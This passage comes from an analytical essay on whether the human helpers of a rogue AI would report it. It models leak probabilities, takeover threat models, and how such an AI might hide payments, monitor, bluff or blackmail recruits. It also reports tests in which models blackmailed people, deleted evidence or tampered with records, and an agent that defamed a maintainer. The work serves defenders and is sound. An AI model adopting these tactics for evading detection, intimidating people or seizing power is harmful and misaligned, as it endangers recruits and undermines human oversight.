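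Russian handlers also make mistakes that help investigators. In one case that RUSI recounts, three saboteurs in Europe each received about $1,000 in cryptocurrency, and analysts traced all three payments to the same broker's wallet. If investigators had known about the wallet in time, they might have spotted new saboteurs when the broker paid them. In most cases, though, the authorities identify a handler's wallet only after making arrests.

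An AI could open a new wallet for each payment, hold thousands of conversations at once, and would never get tired or curt with a promising recruit. RUSI's *Russia's espionage activity is soaring to Cold War levels* reports, however, that Russian services generally consider remote handling unreliable. Human handlers have already begun to use AI. In November 2026, the SBU detained a soldier whom Russian officers had recruited through dating profiles with AI-generated photos of women, according to ForUA's *Окупанти завербували зрадника за допомогою штучного інтелекту в Донецькій області*. But AI systems also make mistakes. The agent that pressured a software maintainer in July 2026 gave itself away through its internet traffic.

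Ukraine still has working police, courts and schools, and in a survey published in September 2025, 78 percent of Ukrainians said they trusted the SBU, the country's security service. A student in Ternopil could walk up to an officer and expect a response. Recruits could do the same early in an AI takeover, when the AI still needed people to carry things for it. Later, if the AI had taken over official accounts or won over some officials, recruits might have nowhere safe to report.

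The biggest difference between these saboteurs and a rogue AI's recruits may be the work they are offered. In one breakdown of messages from the public in 2025, the SBU counted 4,985 reports of offers to commit arson and 269 of offers to plant explosives. Almost anyone can see that a stranger who wants a car burned has bad intentions. In the scenarios, an AI's recruits mostly do duller work, such as renting servers, signing a lease or accepting a delivery. People who receive those offers have much less reason to report them.

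## What a pieceworker's defection would be worth

Even if people did report such dull jobs, the police might learn very little. A mafia member can name his superiors in court, but an AI's pieceworker may be able to give the police only one account name, one payment source and one address, and the AI may have stopped using all three by the time they look. Russian intelligence services need layers of middlemen to keep their saboteurs this ignorant, but an AI can do the work of every middleman itself.

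Losing the worker would hardly hurt the AI either. Krook points out that an AI that hires people can do whatever a human body can, such as drive a car, move objects and deal with others face to face. But almost anyone can do these things, and RentAHuman alone lists hundreds of thousands of people offering to. The value of a pieceworker's defection therefore lies in the information the worker provides, and it depends heavily on how many others report too.

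### The chance that somebody reports

Suppose an AI has *n* recruits, and each has the same chance *p* of reporting what they know. Each stays silent with probability 1 − *p*. If their decisions are independent, they all stay silent with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so the chance of at least one report is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If *p* is 1 percent, the chance of at least one report is 63 percent for 100 recruits and 99 percent for 500. If *p* is 0.05 percent, or one in 2,000, the chance is 5 percent for 100 recruits and 22 percent for 500. An AI that wanted to keep the chance below 5 percent could use at most 5 people at the higher rate and 102 at the lower. Nobody knows which rate is closer to the truth, and Ukraine's totals aren't enough to tell.

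One recruit's decision to report is probably not fully independent of another's, since recruits may hear the same lie from the same handler or read the same news. Suppose the AI tells all 500 recruits one cover story, which has an even chance of convincing everybody. If it does, nobody reports. If it fails, each recruit has a 2 percent chance of reporting. Each recruit's overall chance of reporting is still 1 percent, but the chance of at least one report drops from 99 percent under independence to about 50 percent. When the story does fail, though, about ten recruits report, and their reports are much harder to dismiss than a single one.

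Differences between recruits don't protect the AI in the same way. If 495 of the 500 would never report and the other five certainly would, the average is again 1 percent, yet the AI is sure to be reported. To prevent this, it would have to screen out every conscientious person, which is difficult when it hires strangers quickly.

### Estimates from secrets that came out

The best-known attempt to estimate *p* from real cases had a different purpose. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, asked whether popular conspiracy theories, such as the idea that NASA faked the moon landings, could be true given how many people would have had to keep quiet. In his model, *N* people know a secret, and each has a chance *p* per year of exposing it, on purpose or by accident. The chance that somebody does so in a given year is φ = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ, the same formula as before. Treating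 φ as a steady rate of leaks, he put the chance that the secret is out after *t* years at

*L* = 1 − exp(−*t*φ),

where exp means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets.

Grimes estimated *p* from three American secrets: PRISM, the National Security Agency's (NSA) internet surveillance programme, which Edward Snowden revealed in 2013; the Tuskegee study, in which the Public Health Service deceived Black men with syphilis and left them untreated; and misleading forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did, and worked backwards to *p*. PRISM and Tuskegee each gave about 4 in a million per person per year, while the FBI case gave 245 in a million. At the lower rate, a secret shared by 411,000 people, NASA's peak workforce, would have a 95 percent chance of coming out within 3.7 years. A group of 1,257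 could keep the risk below 5 percent for ten years.

These rates would suit a rogue AI. With 500 recruits, the chance of a leak within a year would be 0.2 percent at the lowest rate and 11 percent at the highest. Within a month, it would be about 1 percent even at the highest rate. A month might be all the AI needs, since a plot can succeed even if everyone learns of it afterwards.

Couriers would probably talk more readily than the model implies. Its data come from three large government agencies, two of them security or law enforcement bodies whose staff are expected to keep secrets. Robbins (2017), in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up*, argued that people are less discreet than the model implies. He also objected that three cases are far too few and that the numbers of people involved are guesses.

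The estimates of *p* depend heavily on these guesses. For PRISM, Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA employees, a deliberately high figure meant to favour the conspirators. If only 300 had known, his method would give a *p* 100 times higher. Other choices raise the estimate. He dated the Tuskegee secret from 1947, after penicillin became available, although the study began in 1932. Counting from 1932 would lower that estimate from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million. Secrets that nobody has exposed can't appear in the data, and including them would lower *p* further.

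The original paper also contained a mathematical error. Its graphs showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling as the conspirators died, which is impossible because a secret that has come out stays out. *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016), a comment on the journal's website, pointed this out within days. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced the formula for groups whose size changes. The results for groups of constant size, including those above, did not change.

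For pieceworkers, the most damaging criticism is that a single leak may not be enough. *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (Hagen 2022) shows that it wasn't enough even in Grimes's own cases. In 2006, seven years before Snowden, an AT&T technician named Mark Klein alleged that the company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. The press reported it and Congress took an interest, but little happened. Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study in 1972, had tried several times before. Snowden succeeded where Klein had not because he brought proof. A courier with a screenshot of an odd delivery request has much weaker evidence than Klein had and doesn't know what it shows.

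Drawing on the philosopher M Dentith, Hagen also notes that the people who exposed these three secrets had discovered them through their jobs, without taking part in them. A rogue AI could be exposed in the same way. A landlord, a bank clerk or a moderator on a hiring site might notice something that no courier can see, and could report it without admitting to any wrongdoing.

Grimes accepted that only people who know about a deception should count towards *N*, which leaves out unwitting recruits. The later *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) argued that compartmentalisation can't protect a false scientific claim, because other scientists check it. Nobody checks a courier's parcels like this. If only five of an AI's 500 recruits understand what they are part of, the other 495 can report only that a job seemed strange. If each of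 the five has a 1 percent chance of reporting the plot, the chance that defenders hear about it is about 5 percent.

But an AI would find it hard to keep *n* small. Ross, in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, observes that the argument from leaks can't rule out a small conspiracy that never needs new members. An AI that hires a different stranger for every errand needs new people constantly. If it uses ten new people a week, 520 people will have seen something by the end of a year. It could send the same ten people on every errand instead, but then each would have far more to tell.

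### Making small reports useful

Since most reports would lead nowhere, the formula needs one more term. Let *u* be the chance that a report leads defenders to something they can seize or shut down, such as a server or an account still in use. If the reports are independent, the chance of at least one useful report is

1 − (1 − *pu*)ⁿ.

With 500 recruits, a *p* of 1 percent and a *u* of 10 percent, this probability is 39 percent, compared with a 99 percent chance of receiving any report. If better police work raised *u* to 50 percent, it would rise to 92 percent. Because only the product of *p* and *u* matters, doubling *u* helps as much as doubling *p*, without requiring anyone to persuade frightened recruits to talk.

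The main way to raise *u* is to pool reports. Suppose a woman in one city tells the police that a client had her rent a storage unit for no clear reason, and a man in another city tells them he drove a crate to the same unit. An officer who saw only one report might reasonably close the file, but someone who sees both has a place to watch and two accounts to compare. With 500 recruits and a *p* of 1 percent, the chance of at least three reports is 88 percent. With 100 recruits it is 8 percent, so pooling helps most against a large network.

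Reports can be matched only if they have something in common, such as a wallet, a device, a phone number or an address. An AI could use a new account and wallet for each errand, but physical goods would be harder to separate. Equipment for a laboratory has to reach the laboratory, however many couriers carry it. The money also has to come from somewhere, and analysts have already traced payments to three Russian saboteurs back to one broker. Thousands of honest customers use the same warehouses and brokers, so some matches will be coincidences, and investigators would want two or three details to match before acting.

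Hiring platforms hold many of the records that would help, but these records have gaps. Mehta and Deshkumar describe how a client on RentAHuman can get work done and then close the task without formally hiring the worker. The worker gets no pay, and the site may have no clear record of who did the job. They propose requiring clients to pay or formally reject applicants before closing a task, and requiring sites to disclose whether a client is an AI agent. They meant these rules to protect workers, but the rules would also show defenders whom to contact after one worker had reported a client.

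Banks can find people who never report anything. Since 2016, European police forces and banks have run a joint operation against money mules, who move stolen money for criminals, and their recruiters. In autumn 2021, about 400 banks and other financial institutions took part and reported 7,000 fraudulent transactions, according to the European Banking Federation's *EMMA 7 press release* (2021). The operation identified 18,351 mules but only 324 recruiters, about 57 mules for each recruiter. The next year, around 1,800 institutions took part, and the operation identified 8,755 mules and 222 recruiters (European Banking Federation, 2022). In 2023, 2,822 institutions took part, and it identified 10,759 mules and 474 recruiters (European Banking Federation, *Paper trail ends in jail time for 1013 money mules*).

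The number of mules per recruiter fell from 57 to 39 to 23 as more banks joined. Wider sharing of records may have helped investigators trace mules to their recruiters, but the operation also changed in other ways, such as the countries and months it covered. One recruiter can hire dozens of mules, so the ratio doesn't reveal how many recruiters escaped. The figures do show that financial records can expose thousands of low-level helpers in a few months. Getting from those helpers to their recruiter would be harder with a rogue AI, because the recruiter might be a program with no home address.

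### How long the AI needs people

All of this depends on the AI continuing to use people. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that advanced AI could remove one of the oldest checks on anyone trying to seize power. Even a dictator needs soldiers to fight, officials to carry out orders and workers to keep the economy going, and any of them may refuse or talk. If AI systems and robots could do all these jobs and obey one person, people's refusal would no longer matter. The new ruler could even replace the supporters who had helped with the coup. The whole army would not need to consist of machines, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when nobody else intervened.

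The argument applies to secrecy as well as obedience. Today, building a private army takes many people a long time, so others would notice. Once AI can automate both the design and manufacture of weapons, the plotters need not involve anyone else. In the formula for leaks, *n* then falls towards zero, and even a very high *p* does not help the defenders.

In 2025, Forethought was writing about AI far more capable than any that existed then. Its typical human plotter is a head of state or the chief executive of an AI company, who already commands an organisation and wants to remove people from it. An AI that has escaped onto rented servers has no organisation, so it must start by recruiting people. An AI that stays inside its developer may not need recruits. In August 2026, Ajeya Cotra described a route to takeover in which AI agents gradually gain control of an AI company from within while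 its staff keep supplying them with computing power. On that route, defenders would have few recruits to persuade to defect and would depend on employees who noticed something wrong.

Defenders can reply that an AI would still need people for some time, at least if it works from outside. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, and that mass production could bring this below $1, so price is not the main obstacle. Robots still need considerable technical progress before they can match people at every physical task. Until then, an AI would need somebody to connect servers, receive deliveries and repair machines.

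A report would do the most damage early on, when the AI has few places to retreat to, but that is also when the fewest people could make one. Suppose the AI has ten recruits and a single site, *p* is 1 percent, and half of all reports lead defenders to a site. The chance that they find it is about 5 percent. Later, with 500 recruits and 20 sites, the chance of at least one useful report is 92 percent, but the AI may lose only one of its 20 sites as a result.

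Once robots can do the work, the AI can let its recruits go. Grimes thought that removing conspirators quickly would spread panic among the rest and make them more likely to talk. This might happen in a laboratory whose staff know one another, but couriers who have never met would stop getting messages, and anything they reported later would describe a network the AI no longer used.

Early reports are also the easiest to overlook, because the police may not yet know to look for a rogue AI. They would probably file a complaint about a strange tenant under petty fraud. If they keep these files searchable, a complaint from March may help them find a server in June. The AI's first helpers may also know more than the couriers who come later, since someone has to own the company, sign the lease and open the bank account. A person who has done all three can identify the company and its bank account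 as well as the address.

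## Whether the AI could watch and punish its recruits

The AI would have most reason to watch the helpers who could tell defenders the most, such as someone who signed a lease and opened a bank account for it. Mafias and insurgent groups also watch their members and have often killed informers, but doing so takes people and leaves evidence. An AI could watch its recruits by itself, but it would still need a machine or another recruit to punish them physically.

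### What deterring informers costs a human group

The political scientist Jacob Shapiro asked in *The terrorist's dilemma* (2013) whether the tools that terrorist groups use to monitor and discipline their members create weaknesses that governments can exploit. Marone (2014) explains in a review of the book that leaders have to delegate work to people who don't fully share their aims, and that secrecy lets those people do as they like. Leaders can keep them in line by demanding reports and accounts, but the police may find these papers. Shapiro could test his theory on the internal files of al-Qaeda in Iraq because Coalition forces had captured them in 2007.

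One of Shapiro's cases fits the theory badly. Between 1976 and 1979 the Provisional IRA, which fought British rule in Northern Ireland, reorganised its fighters into cells, created an internal security squad and trained members to resist interrogation. It became more secure and more efficient without losing much control. Shapiro attributes this to new "organizational technology", which he thinks is rare among terrorists. Marone wonders whether groups can escape the dilemma more easily than Shapiro suggests. However, the British army ran an agent, code-named Stakeknife, inside the security squad. An AI handler would change how a secret group works much more than anything the IRA tried.

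Fear of punishment also affects people who only know about a group. Berman, Shapiro and Felter (2011), in *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?*, modelled the choice facing Iraqi civilians who knew who the insurgents were and could tell the government or keep quiet. In the version of the model that includes retaliation, a community shares what it knows when

*n* < *g* + *v* − (*r* + *s*).

Here *n* is how strongly people prefer rebel control, *g* is the value of the government's services, and *v* is the harm people suffer from the rebels' attacks on the government. The rebels can discourage informing by retaliating, which does harm *r*, or by providing services worth *s*. Suppose *n* is 5, *g* is 3, *v* is 4 and *s* is zero. Without retaliation, the right side is 7, which is more than *n*, so people inform. If the rebels can do 3 units of harm to a community that informs, the right side falls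 to 4 and people keep quiet.

Retaliation (*r*) discourages informing because it happens only if someone talks. The rebels' other violence (*v*) also hurts people who stay silent, so it gives them a reason to inform. Consistent with this, *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (Shaver and Shapiro, 2021) found that tips to Coalition forces in Iraq rose after insurgents killed civilians and fell after government forces did so by accident.

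The evidence for the retaliation term is weaker. Berman and colleagues tested their theory on data from 104 Iraqi districts and found that small reconstruction projects reduced violence, as the theory predicts, but they tested the effect of public services, not of retaliation. The model also describes civilians, who can often inform anonymously. An AI's recruit may be the only person who knew a particular address, so the AI could easily guess who had revealed it.

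### What changes when the handler is an AI

A human handler has limited time, so an organisation that wants to check on more recruits has to trust more people to do it. An AI could pay close attention to every recruit at once. It would remember what each had told it and notice when someone who used to answer within minutes began to take hours. If it had access to their phones, it might also know their location or read their other messages. Russian handlers sometimes demand this kind of access by telling a recruit to install a program that monitors the phone, according to *Game over. Analysis of Russian methods of recruiting Ukrainian teenagers*, an article by the Ukrainian outlet Texty.org.ua.

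The AI's simplest response to a recruit whose loyalty was in doubt would be to drop them. It could stop writing to them, close the accounts they knew about and move anything it kept at the address. Nobody would get hurt, but a report the recruit made a week later would be much less useful. For most pieceworkers, this seems more likely than revenge because it takes little effort and attracts no attention.

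Watching recruits would still create some of the risk that Shapiro describes. An AI that keeps files on 500 recruits has to store them somewhere. If defenders seized the server and could read it, they would get a list of names that no single recruit could have given them, much as Coalition forces did when they captured al-Qaeda's files.

### Control at a distance in Ukraine

Russian handlers have killed recruits they never met. In Ukraine's Ivano-Frankivsk region, two teenagers aged 15 and 17 were carrying a bomb to a station. Their handler tracked them through the phone network and detonated the bomb when they arrived. One died and the other lost both legs. LB.ua attributes this account to Olena Semykina, the SBU adviser, who says that handlers effectively use such couriers as suicide bombers.

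Semykina's account doesn't suggest that the two had informed on anyone, so the case shows what a distant handler can do to a courier, but not how handlers treat informers. The handler could harm them from a distance only because they were carrying explosives, which somebody had to make. The story could frighten a recruit into obedience, but the SBU uses it to warn schoolchildren that people who take these jobs may die.

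More often, handlers rely on threats. The Texty.org.ua article describes how a recruiter assures a teenager that nothing can happen to a minor. After the first crime, the recruiter quotes the criminal code, which sets the age of responsibility at 14, and threatens to tell the parents or publish intimate photos. Viktor Yahun, a former deputy head of the SBU, says the recruiter wants the child to feel "that there is no way out". An AI could do all of this by text message. The article doesn't show how often such threats work, and adults may be harder to isolate than teenagers.

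### Blackmail and cover-ups in tests

AI systems have already tried blackmail in experiments. In 2025 Lynch and other researchers working with Anthropic let models from several developers read the email of a fictional company. In the best-known scenario, the model learned that an employee who was having an affair was about to replace it. Many models threatened to reveal the affair. Claude Opus 4 did so in up to 96 percent of runs, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*. The researchers deliberately forced the models to choose between failure and harm, as Fortune (2025) reported, and they noted that real situations usually offer other options.

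Every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has avoided blackmail in this test, but a perfect score can be misleading. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) found that training a model on cases similar to the test lowered its blackmail rate but didn't improve its behaviour in separate audits. Training it to advise people on their ethical dilemmas improved both. Anthropic adds that its audits still can't rule out that Claude would choose to take catastrophic action in some situation.

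Better training makes an AI less likely to go rogue, but it is little evidence of how a rogue AI would treat its recruits. The 2025 results are more relevant. Nobody had told the models to use the affair, so they had worked out for themselves that a secret in someone's email could give them power over that person. An AI that had read a recruit's messages could do the same.

A second set of experiments tested whether AI systems would help silence an informer. In *I must delete the evidence*, Rivasseau (2026) told models to monitor staff messages at a fictional company and obey its chief executive. An employee finds evidence of fraud, plans to tell the FBI, and goes to see the executive. He then writes to a colleague that he is trapped and bleeding in the basement. The executive tells the AI that the matter has been "taken care of... permanently" and orders it to delete the employee's messages.

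Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times on each of 16 models. Twelve models deleted the evidence in at least half of their runs, and seven of these did so every time. Four never did, and one of them, GPT-5.2, tried to get help for the employee in all ten runs. The models were following an order, so the experiment doesn't show that they would silence an informer without one. Some of them may also have realised it was a test.

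Newer models differ just as widely. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) had a fictional founder ask an AI agent to help hide a $35,000 payment to himself from investors. DeepSeek V4 tampered with company records in all 20 of its runs, GPT-5.5 in 13, Claude Opus 4.8 in one and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in none. In another scenario, Gemini 3.1 Pro found a confidential personnel file and helped a user blackmail a fellow board member. The researchers adjusted their scenarios to provoke failures, so they warn against using the rates to rank models.

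In one run of the fraud scenario, GPT-5.5 sent the misleading notice to investors, then found stronger evidence of fraud and, against the founder's wishes, used the founder's laptop to warn the company's lawyer and the investors. If a rogue AI used commercial models to watch its recruits, some of those models might inform on it. It could avoid this problem by using copies of itself or models that had proved obedient. Human groups don't have this option, because any guard or enforcer may have doubts.

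### The attack on an engineer

In February 2026, outside any test, an AI agent calling itself MJ Rathbun publicly attacked a person who had rejected its code. The agent had offered the code to matplotlib, a widely used software library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the library, rejected it partly because the project requires a human to take part in new contributions. The agent looked him up online and published an article of about 1,100 words attacking him by name. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, a series of posts about the affair, Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he had seen sided with the agent.

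In *Rogue AI is already here*, Krueger (2026) treated the attack as proof that AIs have begun to turn against people, without mentioning that a person was running the agent. That person came forward anonymously in mid-February and called the project a "social experiment", according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*. The operator denied ordering the article or reading it in advance, but had set up the agent to work with little supervision and often answered its questions with "you respond, dont ask me". The file that defined the agent's personality described it as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to stand down. The operator may have written those lines, but the agent could edit the file and may have added some of them.

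The agent's activity records support the claim that it acted alone. The Shamblog, Shambaugh's website, reports that the agent published the article eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity at regular intervals, day and night. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent wrote the piece without instructions or approval at 75 percent, that the operator directed or approved the attack at 20 percent, and that a human was posing as an AI at 5 percent. Even in the most likely case, the operator contributed to the attack through careless instructions and, by The Shamblog's count, left the agent running for six days afterwards.

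Shambaugh was not a recruit, and the attack failed to change his mind. It led strangers to analyse the agent's records, and within weeks its account was inactive. But Shambaugh regards himself as unusually well prepared. He recognised at once that the writer was an AI, had already removed his personal details from commercial databases, and had time to publish a reply the same day. A courier with a criminal secret would be a much easier target. Shambaugh also points out that one person with a hundred such agents could do this to thousands of people, and a rogue AI could presumably run as many agents as its servers could support.

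### Why punishment is harder than watching

Violence is much harder to automate than defamation. An AI that wanted to hurt an informer would have to hire someone unless it controlled a suitable machine. Almost anybody can see that such a job is a serious crime. If the AI asked ten people and each had a 10 percent chance of reporting the request, the chance of at least one report would be 65 percent. Some of the people who accepted might be undercover police officers.

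The AI could also hurt only a limited number of people. Suppose it could have two informers attacked before the police caught the attackers it had hired. If ten recruits informed at about the same time, each would face a 20 percent chance of attack. If 100 did, the chance would fall to 2 percent. A similar fall in the risk of retaliation helped make defection worthwhile in the earlier example of the pieceworker. Defenders who had found one of the AI's accounts could therefore make recruits safer by approaching all of them at once.

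This safety in numbers doesn't protect recruits from exposure, because an AI could publish the secrets of 100 people almost as easily as those of two. Blackmail is therefore a more realistic danger for most recruits than murder. It loses some of its force once a recruit has confessed to the police, at least if the secret is the work they did for the AI, such as making a delivery. But the AI could still threaten to publish other secrets, such as intimate photos.

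Punishing one recruit would also do little to deter the others. When the Viet Cong killed a defector's family, people nearby knew about it and why. An AI's couriers have never met, so they would hear of a punishment only if it reached the news or the AI told them. A message from the AI about the attack would give the police evidence and show unwitting couriers that their client was not a delivery firm. The AI therefore has little to gain from revenge once a pieceworker has talked. It might retaliate anyway, since the attack on Shambaugh brought the agent no benefit either.

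Threats deter informing only while silence is clearly safer, and they can even drive people to the police. Suppose the AI punishes 20 percent of informers but also wrongly punishes 5 percent of recruits who stay silent. Informing then adds only 15 percentage points to a recruit's risk of punishment. An AI that reads its recruits' messages might make few such mistakes, but if the police raid a warehouse that six people knew about, it may have to guess who talked. A recruit who gets a new demand after every job may also decide that obeying will never end the danger.

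Every threat also leaves a record. A recruit can show it to an officer, who may be able to trace the account behind it or match it with threats to other people. As with job offers, the more people the AI threatened, the more likely somebody would be to report it. Deleting the evidence is difficult when another company holds a copy. In the July 2026 incident, GitHub removed what the agent had left behind even though the agent had edited its posts, according to The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests*.

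The AI also can't monitor everything a recruit does. It may see everything on a phone, but it can't hear a conversation in a kitchen if the phone and every other connected device are somewhere else. The student in Ternopil reported her recruiter by speaking to a police officer, whereas the employee in Rivasseau's scenario sent his accusation and call for help through the system the AI was monitoring. A recruit could also ask a relative to go to the police for them. The AI might notice that a phone had been switched off for an afternoon, but people switch off their phones for many innocent reasons.

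Paying informers could expose them. Berman and colleagues suggest this as one reason a government might offer a community better services instead of buying information from individuals. If the AI could see recruits' bank accounts, a sudden payment from the police would reveal who had talked.

### Whether a false belief would be enough

Recruits decide whether to defect based on how likely they think retaliation is, so an AI that could convince them it saw everything would hardly need to watch them. Suppose the true chance of retaliation against the pieceworker with the better offer, from the earlier example, is one in 1,000. If the pieceworker knew this, defecting would be worth about $8,500 to them. If they believed the chance was one in five, defecting would be worth −$91,000, and they would stay.

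No published experiment seems to have tested whether people keep quiet because they believe an AI is watching them. The Ukrainian cases suggest that a bluff can work for a while. A recruiter who tells a teenager that prison is now certain is exaggerating, but the teenager can't easily check.

Isolation would make such a bluff last longer. A recruit who has never met another won't find out that someone informed and was still safe months later. Defenders would have to spread that news themselves, as radio stations did by broadcasting former LRA fighters. An AI's former recruits could speak with their names and voices disguised. This would backfire if the AI then harmed one of them and the public heard about it.

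To bluff someone who thinks they work for a courier firm, the AI would have to give up the disguise that kept them from wanting to report it. It would probably save such threats for people who already knew or suspected the truth, such as paid accomplices, blackmail victims and insiders. These people also have the most to tell, so their false belief that the AI could watch and punish them could protect it where it is most vulnerable, even if most couriers never heard the threats.

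Officials could accidentally strengthen the belief if they warned informers only that the AI might be reading their messages. They would do less harm if they also explained what the AI probably couldn't see, and told informers to leave their phones at home and talk to an officer in person.

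## Whether defenders could make a believable offer of amnesty and protection

A recruit who leaves the phone at home and talks to an officer in person still has to trust the officer's promises. In the earlier example, the pieceworker with the better offer would report the AI only if they thought the amnesty had at least a 93 percent chance of holding. Few governments have that much trust among people who have broken the law, and a rogue AI would have several ways to reduce it.

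### Why a state might break its promise

Defenders will promise a recruit a lot in exchange for information. Once they have it, keeping the promise costs money and may be unpopular, while breaking it lets them punish someone who helped an enemy. A recruit who foresees this stays silent, and both sides lose a deal they wanted. Economists call this a commitment problem. It can arise even when the prosecutor is sincere, because a different prosecutor or government may later have to honour the deal.

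The state's need for future informants gives it some reason to keep its word. Suppose officials value punishing one informant at $50,000, counting the reward they would save and the public approval they would gain, and value each future informant's evidence at $20,000. If breaking their promise would scare off ten future informants, they would lose evidence worth $200,000, so they keep the promise. If they expect only two more informants, they would lose at most $40,000, so they break it. Mafia prosecutors always need more witnesses, but a campaign against one rogue AI might end, and officials would then no longer need its former recruits. They would still want mafia and cartel members to trust them, which gives the AI's recruits some indirect protection.

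A law can take the decision away from officials who might be tempted to break a deal, and a court can hold them to it. Colombia's promise to its former guerrillas had a law, a court and international attention behind it, but it has still gone badly for many of them.

### The killings of former FARC members

In 2016 the Colombian government signed a peace accord with the Revolutionary Armed Forces of Colombia (FARC), a guerrilla army it had fought for more than 50 years. About 14,000 fighters laid down their weapons, according to *Colombia's new government* (Lederer, 2026). Those who had committed serious crimes could get lighter punishment by testifying before a new tribunal, the Special Jurisdiction for Peace (JEP). Unlike informants who defect one by one, the fighters left together under a treaty, but they also had to trust a state they had fought.

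By October 30, 2026, the tribunal had counted 533 murders among those who disarmed, El País' *Firmantes del Acuerdo de Paz han sufrido homicidios y otras violencias* (2026) reports. The United Nations mission in Colombia had verified 501 murders by late September, along with 185 attempted murders and 56 forced disappearances, according to *ONU destacó relevancia de Acuerdo de Paz para Gobierno de Colombia* (Fernández Sosa, 2026). The tribunal also counts 1,584 victims of forced displacement, and calculates that 17 percent of those who disarmed have been murdered or suffered another grave abuse.

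On the tribunal's figures, about 4 percent of the former fighters have been murdered in ten years, or roughly 400 per 100,000 each year. Colombia's overall murder rate is about 25 per 100,000. Some of this gap would probably exist without the accord, because former fighters are mostly men and many live in regions where armed groups are still active. But a 4 percent risk would be enough to stop the pieceworker with the better offer from reporting, since the cutoff in that case was a 3 percent chance of retaliation. That calculation valued the harm at only $500,000, far less than most people would value their own lives.

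Dorado Suaza (2026), in *12 signatories of Colombia’s peace process killed so far in 2026*, quotes Francisco Daza of the Peace and Reconciliation Foundation, who says the perpetrator is unknown in 70 to 80 percent of killings of former fighters, community leaders and human rights defenders. So a state can keep its promise not to punish people and still fail to protect them from being killed.

The authorities often knew where former fighters were in danger. *JEP alerta por violencia contra firmantes de paz* (Morón, 2026) reports that Colombia's ombudsman found that 67 percent of the murders took place in municipalities with an active early warning. In 2025 officials carried out at least 70 emergency evacuations of former fighters in imminent danger, the UN Verification Mission in Colombia reported, but 45 were still murdered that year, 36 percent more than in 2024. The pace seems to have slowed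 in 2026. Prosecutors report a fall, and the tribunal counted 18 murders in the first ten months.

The promise of leniency is now also in doubt. Abelardo de la Espriella, who became president in August 2026, has threatened to dismantle the tribunal. According to Dorado Suaza, the agency that helps former fighters return to civilian life reportedly faces a 37 percent budget cut in 2027, and the tribunal's president has warned of losing about $31 million. A fighter who testified years ago relied on a promise that a later government may refuse to fund, and the tribunal can't do much to enforce that promise without money.

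Yet more than 11,000 former fighters remain in the process, which shows that a badly kept promise need not drive most people back to their old organisation. It doesn't show that they trust the state, because many may have had nowhere else to go after handing over their weapons. Such a promise may do more damage to the next offer, because anyone still deciding whether to come forward can read about the murders.

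An AI's recruits would probably face less violence than Colombia's former fighters, since the AI would have to hire people to attack them. But the political risk could be similar, because a courier who confesses under one government may depend on the next one for protection.

### Whether existing exemptions would cover an AI's recruits

Several countries already waive punishment for some people who have dealt with a hostile foreign service. Ukraine's treason law, Article 111 of its Criminal Code, exempts a citizen who reports a foreign recruiter in time. According to the English text in KHPG's *The practice of application of Article 111 of the Criminal Code*, the citizen must have done nothing to carry out the task, and must voluntarily tell the authorities about the task and their ties to whoever gave it. Because the exemption is written into the law, the citizen doesn't have to negotiate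 for it.

The exemption would do little for someone hired by an AI. It covers tasks from a foreign state, a foreign organisation or their representatives, and a rogue AI running on rented servers would hardly count as any of these. The recruit would also usually face ordinary charges, such as fraud or money laundering, rather than treason, and the exemption doesn't affect those charges.

The Ukrainian exemption also excludes foreigners and anyone who has already acted for the recruiter. A courier who has delivered one parcel can't use it, so it encourages people to report recruitment attempts but not to defect once they have started work.

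Germany is more flexible. Section 98 of its Criminal Code punishes people who work for a foreign power to obtain state secrets, or who offer to. A court may reduce or waive the punishment if the agent voluntarily stops and tells the authorities what they know. An agent who acted under pressure from the foreign power is not punished under the section if they stop voluntarily and disclose everything they know without delay. *Foreign Experience of Bringing to Criminal Responsibility for High Treason* draws the same contrast between Ukraine, which requires that the person has not begun the task, and Germany, Poland and Belarus, which require them to stop voluntarily and meet further conditions.

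A rule like Germany's would suit an AI's recruits better, because it allows leniency even after the first job and treats blackmail victims most generously. But Germany's rule currently applies only to agents of a foreign power. For those who acted without pressure, leniency also depends on a judge, so the police can't promise it to them.

American prosecutors rely mainly on individual bargains. If a defendant cooperates, the prosecutor can ask the court for a lower sentence, even one below the legal minimum. An AI's recruit could get such a deal, because eligibility does not depend on whom the defendant worked for. But the statute rewards "substantial assistance in the investigation or prosecution of another person", and an AI is not a person in law. A courier whose information led police to a server, but to no human offender, might not qualify.

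Prosecutors could avoid this difficulty by dropping charges or signing an agreement not to prosecute. The US Supreme Court ruled in Santobello v. New York (1971) that when a guilty plea rests on a prosecutor's promise, the prosecution must keep that promise. But cooperation agreements usually let the prosecutor judge whether the help was good enough, and they normally bind only the office that signed them. A defendant with a lawyer can negotiate these terms, but a recruit who was paid $75 to carry three boxes will probably never learn that they exist.

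### Whom AI whistleblower laws protect

Legislators have begun to write laws for people who report dangers from AI, but these laws are designed for employees. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that whistleblower laws prohibit employers from retaliating against workers who disclose wrongdoing through the proper channels. A worker who suffers retaliation can typically sue or complain to an agency, and may receive money or get their job back.

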